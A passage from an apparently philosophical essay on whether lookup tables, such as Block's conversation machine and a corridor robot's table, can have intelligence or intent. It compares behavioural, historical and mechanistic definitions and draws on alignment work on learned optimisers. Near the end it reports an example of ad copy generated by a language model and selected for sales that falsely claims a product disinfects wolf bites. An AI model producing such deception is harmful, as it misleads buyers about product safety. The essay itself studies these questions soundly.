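Block thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more, but doesn't think he has to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, one could reject it without having a better definition. That is a fair way to refute a definition, but it makes the argument hard to apply to the corridor. The planner there compares a handful of totals, which is hardly rich processing, so Block's argument gives no reason to call the planner's robot intelligent either.

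He is also less certain of premise 4 than his toaster comparison implies. He admits that he isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work by lookup too. On some theories of how words get their meaning, "intelligence" would refer to whatever people's minds do, so he would have to call his machine intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can grant that God would exist in that case and still be an atheist. Likewise, Block can rely on the evidence from psychology that people don't search through stored conversations, but his confidence about the machine then depends partly on how people's minds work.

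The remaining complaint is that the machine runs out of conversation after an hour, so a judge who kept the length of the test secret could expose it. Block replies that programmers could store longer conversations, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. An objector may answer that a person could go on for ever if boredom, forgetting and death didn't interfere. Block agrees, but the objector then has to distinguish a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motivation, and say what those mechanisms would do with unlimited memory. A behaviourist can't define intelligence in these terms, because they describe what is going on inside.

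Supposing that people never died wouldn't by itself help the behaviourist. Nobody knows whether human long-term memory can erase what it stores. If it can't, it would eventually fill up and normal conversation would break down, so a definition that required people to converse normally for ever would exclude them. The complaint about time doesn't apply to the corridor's full table anyway, since its 50 rows cover every situation there, however long the robot runs.

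### Monday's thoughts and Tuesday's

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that everyone who shares the intuition about Blockhead should explain it. Their version of Blockhead is a robot double of an ordinary person. It contains a chip that stores every possible sequence of impacts on that person's body over 150 years, and the response the person would make to each. The sequences form a tree, and at any moment one "node" of it is active. That node lists the possible next inputs, with a response to each. The input that arrives determines the robot's response and the next active node.

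What happens to Blockhead on Monday affects which node is active on Tuesday, but not the contents of that node, which were on the chip from the start. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that sends the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The ingredients of the sauce don't depend on how she cooked the duck. But a person's thoughts on Tuesday develop partly out of the thoughts she had on Monday. If a brain scientist used a probe to put the crucial step of a proof into her head, announcing the proof would not be a sign of her intelligence. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also think that causing other beliefs is part of what makes a state a belief. For example, believing that the shop is shut on Sundays and that today is Sunday tends to produce the belief that the shop is shut today.

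This is more informative than "richness", because it identifies what is missing. However, a computer that runs an ordinary program also follows fixed rules, and its past only determines which state it is in now. The difference seems to be how the states are built. Suppose a woman tells a friend on Monday that her dog has died. That one change in the friend's memory affects what he says on Tuesday, whether she turns down a walk, mentions a vet's bill or starts to cry. In Blockhead's tree, the reply to each of these is a separate entry, and the entries fit together only because the programmers were careful. Blockhead's past influences its replies, but it has no lasting belief about the dog that all the replies depend on.

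The corridor's planner has no such belief either, since it starts afresh in each cell. But the steps within each of its decisions are causally connected. It gets the 8 for stepping right from cell 3 by subtracting 1 from the 9 for cell 4, so if the 9 changed, the 8 would change too. In the full table, altering the row for cell 4 would leave the row for cell 3 unchanged. So a test based on causal connections can distinguish the two robots, though Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require connections far more extensive than one subtraction before they call something a thinker.

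They think Blockhead refutes only one kind of functionalism, which they call input-output functionalism. On this view, anything inside a creature that links inputs to outputs in the right way is a mind, just as anything that turns small signals into matching larger ones is an amplifier. But they believe that ordinary people already expect thoughts to develop from earlier thoughts. A functionalist who builds this expectation into the definition of belief can agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent.

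### A body controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke gave a second counterexample in 1983, which Alex Byrne quotes and discusses in *Interpretivism*. A computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer contains a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given a past history and a current stimulation. The body therefore acts just as a human would in any circumstances. Peacocke denies that it has any beliefs or desires, and calls it "a Martian marionette".

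Beliefs and desires are closer to intent than intelligence is, so this example matters more for the corridor. But the word "marionette" suggests that somebody on Mars is controlling the body, which may account for some of the example's appeal. Byrne thinks the Martians and the distance are misleading and unnecessary. He argues that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should make no difference to our considered opinion about the body's mental life. That leaves a robot like Block's, and Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict on it debatable.

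Christina Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, rejects the verdict. She defends a form of interpretationism, accepts its implication that Block's machine and Peacocke's marionette both think, and argues that the intuitions against this can be discredited.

### What the intuition may be tracking

One way to discredit the intuition is to trace it to everyday cases of lookup. A pupil who has learned the answers by heart is lost when the teacher changes the question, and a chess player who follows a chart of expert moves is helpless if the rules change. People are right to say that neither understands, because in ordinary life lookup goes with this kind of failure. Block stipulates that his machine does not fail in this way, but a behaviourist can say that readers still judge it as they would judge the pupil.

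Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson use similar cases for the opposite purpose. They say that someone who can find square roots only by looking in a table doesn't fully understand what a square root is, and they regard the verdict on Blockhead as a natural extension of this one. They also point out that experts could add every possible rule change to the chess chart, which would make it bigger but no cleverer. Yet their familiar cases all combine lookup with limited ability. If the page for 50 is missing, the person with the table can't work out that the square root of 50 is just over 7. So the case doesn't show whether we doubt her understanding because she looks things up or because of what she can't do.

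Block also describes a machine whose process is equally unfamiliar but uses no list of stored answers. It is a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and moves a robot as that person would have moved. It could run for a decade with the same apparatus it needs for an hour. Block thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, because it is calculating paths and not doing philosophy, but he admits that his case is incomplete. This verdict seems much easier to doubt than the one about the list, which suggests that the original intuition is specifically about lists. The intuition may come from how little processing a list needs, as Block thinks, or from the limits of all the lists that people have used.

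So the behaviourist can explain how the intuition might be mistaken, but that doesn't show that it is. A judgement people formed about limited tables could still be correct about an unlimited one. The argument about Monday and Tuesday also applies to a table without gaps, because the contents of Tuesday's node would be just as independent of Monday. That argument depends on the claim that thought requires those causal connections, which is easy to accept for reasoning, but a behaviourist about belief and desire need not accept it.

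### From intelligence to intent

If only something that thinks can have an intention, Block's objection also applies to behavioural definitions of intent. Peacocke's objection applies too if we accept Davidson's early account, which explains the intention in an action by a favourable attitude and a belief, because the marionette is supposed to have neither. Carroll and colleagues avoid both objections because they make no claim about the system's mind.

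In a later essay, Block gives an example about action. A series of movements would be throwing if it had one mental cause, but might be a dance to get ants off if it had another, so movements alone don't settle what someone is doing, or why. But a behaviourist can tell the two apart by removing the ants, because the dancer then has no reason to go on. The robot that runs on the full table likewise stops when somebody hands it the parcel.

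Suppose the man who plays two grandmasters copies a knight move that threatens a queen. The grandmaster moved the knight to threaten the queen. The man moved it to copy the grandmaster, which he does to look brilliant, and he may not even have noticed the threat. He has intentions of his own, but copying the move did not give him the grandmaster's. The table's robot also makes moves that came from a planner, but it has no intentions of its own. If copying does not give it the planner's intentions either, it steps right with no intention at all.

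The copier and the full table's robot are not quite alike, because interventions expose the copier. If the grandmaster blundered, the copier would repeat the blunder, and if somebody removed the queen, the copier would still make whatever move the grandmaster made. No change on the full table's list would expose its robot in this way.

### The memorised escape route

People who act on stored answers can have intentions. Suppose a hotel guest memorises the fire plan on her door: left, second door, down three floors, right. When the alarm wakes her that night, she follows these steps without thinking about where each one leads. She still turns left in order to get out. Similarly, a commuter who turns left at the same church out of ten years' habit does so in order to get to work, even when her mind is on something else. Like the driver who brakes at a red light, neither of them compares alternatives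 at the time, so it seems unfair to require the table to compare them.

Even if the guest had not worked out her route beforehand but had learned the steps from a porter she trusted, she would still be following them in order to get out.

The comparison fails because she has her own reason for following the list. Suppose another guest has memorised the same four steps but thinks they are the first clue in a treasure hunt. When his friends wake him, he makes the same turns because he wants to win. The two guests have the same list but different intentions, so the difference must come from something each has besides the list. The table's robot has only the list, and it follows the rows because somebody built it to.

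The commuter's habit can also operate without any intention. On Saturday she sets out for the supermarket, which is to the right, but turns left at the church by mistake. She didn't turn left in order to get to work, because she doesn't want to go there. Yet this is the same trained response that serves her purpose on a Tuesday. A trained response by itself, then, has no intention behind it, and trained responses are the closest thing in a person to the rows of the table.

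Block also describes a man with a phenomenal memory who recites brilliant philosophical conversation that other people wrote for him. If the man wants to seem clever and thinks that memorising the lines will help, Block says, he has at least some thought or reason. So he speaks to impress, though not to refute an argument he can't follow. Block's machine has no such wish, because on his view it has no mental states at all.

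A behaviourist can reply that the extra thing these people have is only more behaviour. If the alarm stops and the porter calls out that it was a mistake, the first guest goes back to bed, while the treasure hunter carries on. The commuter turns round when she notices where she is. A table with enough columns would do all this too. This defence fails for the restricted table, because its robot walks right wherever the parcel is. It works for the full table unless wanting to get out is a state that makes the guest follow her list and is distinct from everything she would do. The behavioural definition denies that wanting is such a state, so the comparison with habit won't persuade anyone who accepts that definition. But the comparison can't support the definition either, because everyone in these examples has wants that explain why they act on what they have stored.

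## How large the table would be and who did the planning

A hotel guest following a table with enough columns could go back to bed when the porter called off the alarm, but somebody would have to fill in that table and store it. Both jobs are easy for the corridor, because the planner can supply the answers quickly and 50 rows fit on a sheet of paper. Critics argue that the table for anything much harder would be too big to exist. They also argue that any planning the table showed would belong to its maker.

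### Counting the rows

The corridor's table stays small because its rows record only the present situation. A sensible reply in a conversation depends on everything the speakers have said so far, so a table for conversation needs a row for each possible history. If k different inputs are possible at each turn, there are k histories of one turn, k × k of two turns and kⁿ of n turns. With 100 possible inputs and 20 turns, the last turn needs 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, rows. The 19 earlier turns add about 1 per cent to that, and a twenty-first turn would multiply the total by about 100.

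A hundred inputs is very few for a conversation. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, considers conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long, in a form of English with only 850 words. A table of all such conversations would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, makes a similar estimate for an hour of typed conversation. He limits the judge to 500 characters per remark and mostly to the 10,000 most common words, which still leaves about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. With 50 exchanges in the hour, the table would need about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ rows (he prints 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but his own figures give the larger number). The volume of the observable universe is about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any particle, so even the rows for the judge's opening remark wouldn't fit in it.

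Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask for it later. An exhaustive table needs one copy of the rest of the conversation for Pradeep, another for Fred and another for Michio. A program with a slot for storing the name needs only one copy. People often suppose that a few tricks like this would shrink the table, but McDermott refuses to allow such slots, because a program that uses enough of them is no longer a table. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson found that Blockhead lacks a lasting state that many later replies depend on, and the slot is a small example of such a state.

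### Two books for adding numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) uses the size of such tables against an argument by John Searle. In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room, answering messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions, without understanding a word. Critics replied that he and the book together would understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

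Levesque thinks this depends on the book. If the book were a good course in Chinese, it would also tell the man how to reply, and he would learn the language by memorising the book. Nobody knows what a book that produced perfect Chinese would contain, so Levesque replaces Chinese with arithmetic. The person in his room can't add. People hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and a book tells the person what to write in reply.

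Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels. The person turns to the chapter given by the first number, then the section given by the second, and continues through the remaining numbers to find the printed total. Levesque agrees with Searle that someone who did this, even from memory, would not be adding.

Book B is a pamphlet containing a 10-by-10 grid with the sums of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns. To add 17 and 24, a person looks up 7 and 4 in the grid, finds 11, writes down 1 and carries 1. He then looks up 1 and 2, adds the carried 1 with another lookup, and writes 4 in front, which gives 41. According to Levesque, anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know that he is doing it.

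Book A, unlike Book B, is too large to exist. It would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque assumes the universe has about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, which is more than most estimates, and even then each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A shorter book wouldn't help, because one with 10²⁰ entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the answer for a randomly chosen list.

Levesque's most useful case, Book C, lies between these two. It relies on a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what engineers could build in 2009. The person uses the device to add the numbers in the list one after another. Levesque counts this as addition because people add the same way at school, using ten digits instead of ten billion. So a process can rely heavily on lookup and still be addition. But if the task were only to add one pair of ten-digit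 numbers, and the person did it with a single lookup, Levesque would say that the person could not add. He is looking for a general ability. Book B needs perhaps one more page to handle lists of any length, while Book A cannot be extended.

He concludes that nothing small enough to exist could produce the right totals without adding. He argues that once a table is too big, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. His last step is a judgement about words, that people would call any such procedure "addition", however odd. That seems right for sums, but the corresponding claim about planning is false. The corridor's three-line rule takes up hardly any space and works in a corridor of any length, yet it never compares one action with another. So ruling out the table doesn't leave the planner as the only candidate.

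### How long a table could keep talking

Block considered adding to the behavioural definition of intelligence a requirement that the system reply sensibly without a combinatorial explosion. He objected that this requirement concerns what happens inside the machine, so a conversation can't test for it. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, argues that a conversation can test for it.

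His argument borrows from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering randomly chosen questions. The proof leaves some chance of error, but asking more questions can make that chance as small as anyone likes. If a machine can reply sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it does so in more than three-quarters of 1,000 randomly chosen ones is at most about 1 in 10²⁷. A machine that passes this test almost certainly has a general capacity to reply sensibly, and a lookup table with that capacity has to be exponentially large. The last step is to estimate how large a table the universe could hold.

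The answer follows from a short formula. English carries about one bit of information per character, because most strings of letters are gibberish, and people speak at about 200 words a minute. With five characters to a word, a judge supplies about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles about 17 times every second. The longest conversation that a table can cover is therefore

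seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works this out for stores of different sizes. Most of his figures assume one bit in every cubic Planck length, a density far beyond any known technology:

| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe | 36.6 seconds |
| As much of it as signals could cross in time to reply | about 27 seconds |
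| A ball the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| The same ball with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Better technology hardly helps, because the length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times larger in radius, the table could cover only 0.6 seconds more. By the same formula, a one-terabyte table would cover about 2.6 seconds. Any program of that size that can hold an ordinary conversation for a minute must be doing something other than retrieving stored conversations.

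### Whether size answers Block

Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceptually possible and that passing a Turing test does not logically guarantee intelligence. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible, even if it could not fit in our universe. Block also anticipated the objection about size. He suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, which would let the whole list fit into a space the size of a head.

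The physical limits do defend a more modest claim against the lookup table objection. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who read Turing as saying only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. A table that can't exist in the actual world isn't a counterexample to that. On this reading, good behaviour is evidence of thinking, and Shieber's figures show how strong that evidence is against one rival explanation, that the machine is using a lookup table. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) asks whether good performance by itself establishes a compact internal organisation that reuses its parts. It does so only when combined with a limit on storage, at least for conversations of more than half a minute.

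The same distinction applies to intent. Carroll and colleagues' claim that one could understand a lookup table as reasoning follows from their definition, whether or not the table would fit in the universe. An investigator who wants to know whether a real recommender plans can rule out that it stores a separate answer for every possible history of every user, but she can't rule out that it follows a compact rule without considering consequences.

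A definition could also take a system's size into account. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score based on storage as well as performance. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the score is log₂ m / (mb). The corridor's full table, with 50 entries of 2 bits, scores 0.056. A table for a corridor of 100 cells has 20,000 entries and scores 0.0004. By this measure, a table becomes less intelligent as it covers more situations, even though the case for describing it by a goal becomes stronger. The score is not behavioural, because two systems with the same policy can differ in size and therefore in score.

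### Tables that people have built

Large tables of perfect play exist for chess endgames. To build one of these tablebases, a program starts from every possible checkmate with a given set of pieces and marks each one as lost for the side to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first.

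Since 2018 the Syzygy tablebases have covered chess positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, whereas a game starts with 32. They hold about 424 trillion positions in about 18 terabytes. The tables for up to six pieces take about 150 gigabytes and those for up to five take about 1 gigabyte, so each extra piece multiplies the storage by more than 100.

These tables store the result of each position. A chess program that uses them looks up each position it could move to and picks the move with the best result for its own side. This is a small search, like the corridor planner's. If somebody ran the program on every position and stored the chosen moves in a new table, a program using that table would play identically without any search. A mechanistic definition that requires search would then ascribe intent to the program with stored results and deny it to the program with stored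 moves. The storage format is a weak basis for that distinction, although a defender can reply that it determines whether the program compares moves.

Roboticists in the 1980s hoped to use tables more widely. Marcel Schoppers coined the term "universal plan" for a plan that gives a robot an action for every situation it might meet. His example was a robot that stacks blocks while a baby knocks them over. The robot wouldn't have to replan each time, because it could look at the blocks and find the right action in its plan. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function from situations to basic actions, which makes it a policy in the sense used here. He argued that explicit universal plans were almost always a bad idea.

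Ginsberg bases his objection on a count of possible plans. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can be in 2ⁿ situations. With 20 sensors there are about a million, so there are 2 to the power of about a million ways to choose the situations in which the robot acts. An electronic circuit could represent a plan more compactly than a list, but by Ginsberg's formula there are at most about 2³⁰⁶⁰⁰⁰ different circuits with 10,000 gates. Almost all plans therefore need larger circuits, and the size they need grows roughly as 2ⁿ.

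Most plans are as aimless as a corridor table filled in by rolling dice, so a claim about almost all plans may not hold for the useful ones, just as it does not hold for the three-line rule. Ginsberg accepted that this was possible but thought that Schoppers still had to show it. He offered the task of stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", which has more than 9! (362,880) situations. Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for it, but with special sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place and which block to move first. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling similarly allowed a robot's perception system to do any amount of computing before it reported. Ginsberg pointed out that such a sensor might as well report "take action 1 now". These robots do look up their actions in a simple plan, but only after the perception system has done the hard part of choosing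 the action.

Other researchers accepted plans that were only approximately right. Ginsberg thought this reasonable for walking or playing a video game, where speed matters more than finding the best action. Nilsson suggested that some entries could be instructions to start planning. Ginsberg replied that the table would then only store plans the robot already had, and the robot would still need a planner for everything else. He accepted preparing for likely events but objected to trying to prepare for every possible one, because even a baby who keeps moving the blocks calls for some invention. A person in that situation might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom.

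### Whose intelligence the table shows

The objection from origin applies to a table of any size. Block wrote of his conversation machine that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers". By the same reasoning, any pursuit of the parcel that the corridor's full table exhibits is the planner's.

McDermott warns against a careless version of this thought, that every program reflects only the minds of the people who wrote it. A program can play a game far better than its programmer and find a forced win that the programmer could never have found. If the program's state at that moment is a belief that it can win, the programmer never held that belief. For example, the chess tablebases include a forced mate that takes 549 moves, which nobody planned, even though somebody wrote the program that found it.

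McDermott thinks that Block's own version of the machine is not a fair contestant in Turing's test, because people write out its list by hand. He imagines an actor at the other end of the line typing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, which is plainly cheating. Next, a vast crowd of actors records a reply to each possible opening remark, and the machine plays back the one that fits. Then the actors work two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded replies for the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no stage at which the machine stops being a channel for the actors' minds.

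Block's contrast with the two-way radio suggests such a stage, when the actors finish before the judge begins. Arguments that proceed by small steps can also mislead. A heap of sand removed one grain at a time disappears without ever crossing a clear line.

Even if the machine passes on its writer's intentions, these aren't the intentions its replies express. Suppose the judge asks about Aunt Bertha's husband, and the machine replies that Herb is in the garden and she means to call him in for lunch. The actor who wrote this reply has no husband called Herb and intended only to write a convincing line. If the machine passes on her intention, it passes on an intention to portray Aunt Bertha, since nobody intended to call Herb in for lunch.

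McDermott also describes a way to fill the table without actors. Suppose a computer program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experience. Programmers use tools that speed a program up by working out some of its steps in advance. Taken to an absurd extreme, such a tool could work out and store a reply to each possible opening remark, then to each possible second remark, and so on for an hour of conversation. The program's original record that Herb is the husband's name would disappear, and "Herb" would instead appear in an enormous number of stored replies. The result is Block's table. Each step leaves the behaviour unchanged, and McDermott sees no point at which the program loses its intelligence. He concludes that if the original program had beliefs, nobody can dismiss the idea that the table has them too.

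The heap is a problem for this argument as well, since each step replaces some computing with its result. McDermott calls the steps "perfectly mindless", and the rules for making them are. But to work out Aunt Bertha's reply to a remark, the tool has to run the model of her mind on that remark, and it does so for every possible conversation. Yudkowsky says of a similar procedure that it would create uncounted numbers of human beings. If the model thinks, then a great deal of thinking took place while the tool was filling the table, which leaves it open whether any takes place afterwards. (The corridor's planner likewise made all its comparisons before anyone switched the robot on.)

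### Three tables with the same entries

McDermott's two tables could match in every entry, yet he disqualifies the actors' one and defends the one made from a program. We can make the same comparison in the corridor. Suppose three robots run on full tables with the same 50 entries:

- Somebody copied the first robot's entries from the planner.
- A tinkerer found the second robot's entries by trial and error. He tried all four actions in each row and kept the one that scored best, preferring to end the run if two actions tied. He began with the rows in which the robot has the parcel, went on to those in which they share a cell, and worked outwards. This took 200 trials, and he never had to calculate a route.
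- Somebody rolled a four-sided die for each of the third robot's rows and happened to get the planner's answer every time.

The last case is possible but very unlikely. There are 4⁵⁰ ways to fill in the table, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine that had generated a billion random tables every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing this one.

All three robots have the same policy and retrieve their moves in the same way, so behavioural and mechanistic definitions both treat them alike. Anyone who wants to distinguish them needs a historical definition, on which a system's intent depends partly on how it came to be as it is:

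| Origin of the entries | Behavioural definition | Mechanistic definition that requires search | Historical definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the planner | intent | no intent | intent |
| Trial and error | intent | no intent | intent, if selection counts |
| Dice | intent | no intent | no intent |

"GAZP vs. GLUT" considers how a table's origin bears on a related question, whether a giant lookup table (GLUT) that behaves like a person is conscious. GAZP stands for the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle, which says roughly that when something talks about being conscious, consciousness is somewhere among the causes of the talk. Yudkowsky observes that a table matching a human brain is extremely improbable, so one should ask where it came from. If somebody calculated it from a description of a brain, he thinks the table is no more conscious than a mobile phone carrying a philosopher's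 voice, and that the consciousness was in what produced the entries. If somebody made every possible table and picked this one, he thinks the consciousness was probably in whatever did the picking.

A philosopher may insist that someone drew the table by pure chance. Yudkowsky's first answer is that the philosopher has now done the picking, by stipulating that this table and no other came up. But he also says what he thinks of a table that really did arise by luck. He thinks it would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. (A reader called Roland commented that he had no difficulty with a conscious table.)

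Davis applies the principle to intent. He thinks nothing keeps choosing actions whose results rank high by some recognisable standard purely by chance, so one should look for intent among the causes. He finds the chance-made table unhelpful as a thought experiment, since people don't learn much about a concept by assuming a miracle. This is sound advice about evidence. Suppose an observer has checked 49 of a table's 50 rows, and all of them send the robot towards the parcel. If she knows that the entries came from the planner, she can be confident that the last row fits too, but if she knows that they came from dice, the chance that it fits is still 1 in 4.

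A behaviourist can accept all of this, because she uses the table's origin only to find out the policy. Once she has checked all 50 rows, she can learn nothing more from the origin about what the robot will do in the corridor. Someone who thinks the lucky table still lacks intent is making a further claim. McDermott mentions Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary double, whom random processes in a swamp assemble into an exact copy of Davidson. Swampman's brain works just as Davidson's does, and he can compare routes and choose between them. A historical definition strict enough to exclude the lucky table would, at least at first, exclude him too, which would mean that he reaches for a glass of water without intending to drink.

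### A maker who wanted something else

The simplest historical definition says that a table has the intent of whoever made it. This is plausible only if the maker wants the robot to fetch the parcel. Suppose a shopkeeper puts the corridor in her window because moving machines attract customers. She copies the planner's answers into the robot because they make it look busy, and she doesn't care whether it ever reaches the parcel. By this definition, the robot steps right in order to attract customers. Her intention explains why the robot is in the window, but it doesn't help predict the robot's next step. The robot steps right even when the street is empty, and it turns round when she moves the parcel, not when the customers move. If she hands it the parcel, it stops, although a robot that stands still attracts nobody.

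Mistakes also make it hard to say that a robot inherits the intent of the person who set up its planner. Suppose a technician wants a robot to keep away from parcels because they are fragile. He means to give the planner a penalty of 10 points for picking one up, but he forgets the minus sign and then copies the planner's answers into the table. The robot now goes after the parcel from every cell. If it inherited his intent, it would be trying to avoid parcels and failing every time.

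One could reply that the table inherits the planner's goal instead of the technician's. That gives the expected answer in both cases, since the planner was maximising the points it got for collecting the parcel. It also requires a rule for choosing between the planner and the person who used it. The obvious rule is to choose the one whose goal fits the table's entries, but then the robot's behaviour determines which goal it has inherited.

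The rule also cannot be applied when nobody planned the behaviour. Davis describes a company that generates advertisements with a language model and keeps the version that sells best. The winning version claims that a product disinfects wolf bites, when the product actually causes cancer. Nobody at the company intended to deceive, and the text may contain the false claim only because it increased sales. Davis's *Photuris* fireflies had no maker, and they send the false signal because it brought their ancestors food. A historical definition can cover both cases if it refers to what selection favoured rather than what anybody wanted. Under that definition, the advertisement makes its claim in order to sell the product, even if the manager who set up the selection process had hoped for an honest advertisement.

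## Definitions that require a process inside the system

Under a mechanistic definition, intent depends only on what the finished system computes, not on where a table's entries came from. Researchers have proposed several processes that intent might require, and their proposals give different results for the corridor. Under some, neither the planner nor the table has intent.

### Search with an explicit objective

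*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The researchers worry that training might produce a neural network that runs its own search, with an objective nobody chose. For example, a network trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for red things instead of doors.

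"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser by its internal structure, not by its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer, not the cap, did the searching.

The corridor's planner is an optimiser by this definition because its candidates are the four actions and its program contains the objective, which is the robot's total points. The full table generates no candidates, so, like the bottle cap, it has a purpose but no goal. Hubinger and colleagues say that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, can never be an optimiser of the kind that worries them.

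Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an observer would infer from behaviour alone. The planner and the full table have the same one. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though it may be only to behave like a brick. They expect systems that search to have more meaningful behavioural objectives, but they admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent one, and the full table shows that it isn't necessary.

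Taken literally, the definition might include the lookup table after all. To find the right row, the robot could check each of the 50 rows against its sensor readings and select the one that matches. This is a search through possible outputs with an explicit test, but the test depends only on whether a row matches the present situation, and not on the action's expected results. Anyone using this definition to decide whether the robot intends to collect the parcel therefore has to add that the system must score candidates by those results.

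### A goal that someone could find and replace

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an Alignment Forum post by a researcher whom Hubinger mentored, requires a little more. It calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and a process that pursues it. The part containing the goal should be compact, and the process should work in a wide range of environments.

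The post explains the idea with finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. In a deterministic automaton, each state and symbol lead to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic one, they may lead to several, and the machine accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent may be far larger. For example, a nondeterministic automaton with 11 states can accept only those strings of *a*s and *b*s whose tenth symbol from the end is *a*, whereas a deterministic one needs 1,024 states.

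A machine built with those 1,024 states is behaviourally nondeterministic by the post's definition, because the nondeterministic description of what it does is simpler, even though its mechanism is deterministic. The full table is likewise a planner by the behavioural definition, although its mechanism is a list.

Adam Shimi, who defended the behavioural position against Ngo, objected in a comment that nobody can build a truly nondeterministic mechanism. Real machines follow either fixed rules or probabilities. This is correct, but the comparison still holds, because a computer can run the 11-state automaton by tracking which states it could be in and updating that record after each symbol. It does not need to list all 1,024 combinations, just as the planner does not need to list all 50 answers.

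To apply this definition, an investigator would look for a small part of the system that redirects everything else when she changes it. If she changes the parcel's value in the planner from 10 points to −10, the robot stops wherever it is. To get the same behaviour from the full table, she would have to rewrite all 25 rows in which the robot doesn't yet have the parcel.

The post leaves out far-sightedness because the mechanical difference between a far-sighted agent and a near-sighted one can be as small as a single number. In the corridor, a planner that looks only one step ahead finds no parcel within reach of cell 3, so moving seems to lose a point for no gain, and the robot stays put. It never gets the parcel, although it has a replaceable goal and a process that pursues that goal, while the full table has neither and always succeeds.

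The post conjectures that behaviourally goal-directed agents will also be mechanistically goal-directed if their goals are complicated enough and their environments diverse enough. The corridor is too simple to refute this. The conjecture depends heavily on how much "cached optimization" a set of rules of thumb can hold, a question the post also raises.

### A plan that lasts

The planner in the corridor discards its calculation as soon as the robot moves, which is enough to rule out intent on Michael Bratman's theory. In 1987 he described intentions as attitudes that control conduct, resist reconsideration and provide starting points for working out means to ends. Someone who intends to visit a friend on Saturday may have settled little else. She works out later which train to catch, and in the meantime she doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go.

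According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks such commitment lets people decide in advance for occasions when they will have no time to think or are likely to think badly. It also lets them coordinate with other people and with their own later selves. He argues that people best secure these benefits if their intentions are consistent with each other and with their beliefs, and if they also intend the steps they believe are necessary to carry those intentions out.

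Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned the theory into a logic that can be used to specify artificial agents. The logic defines when an agent may drop a goal. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, describe two of its forms of commitment. An agent with "fanatical" commitment keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it. An agent with "relativised" commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some other specified condition holds, for example that the customer has cancelled the order.

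We can build a planner that meets this condition by having it store its choice of parcel and keep to it until the robot has the parcel or can no longer reach it. Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and has chosen a parcel in cell 5 when somebody puts a second one in cell 1. The robot can take only one, and going left is now worth 9 points while going right is worth 7. A planner that chooses again turns left, while a fanatically committed one continues right and scores 2 points fewer.

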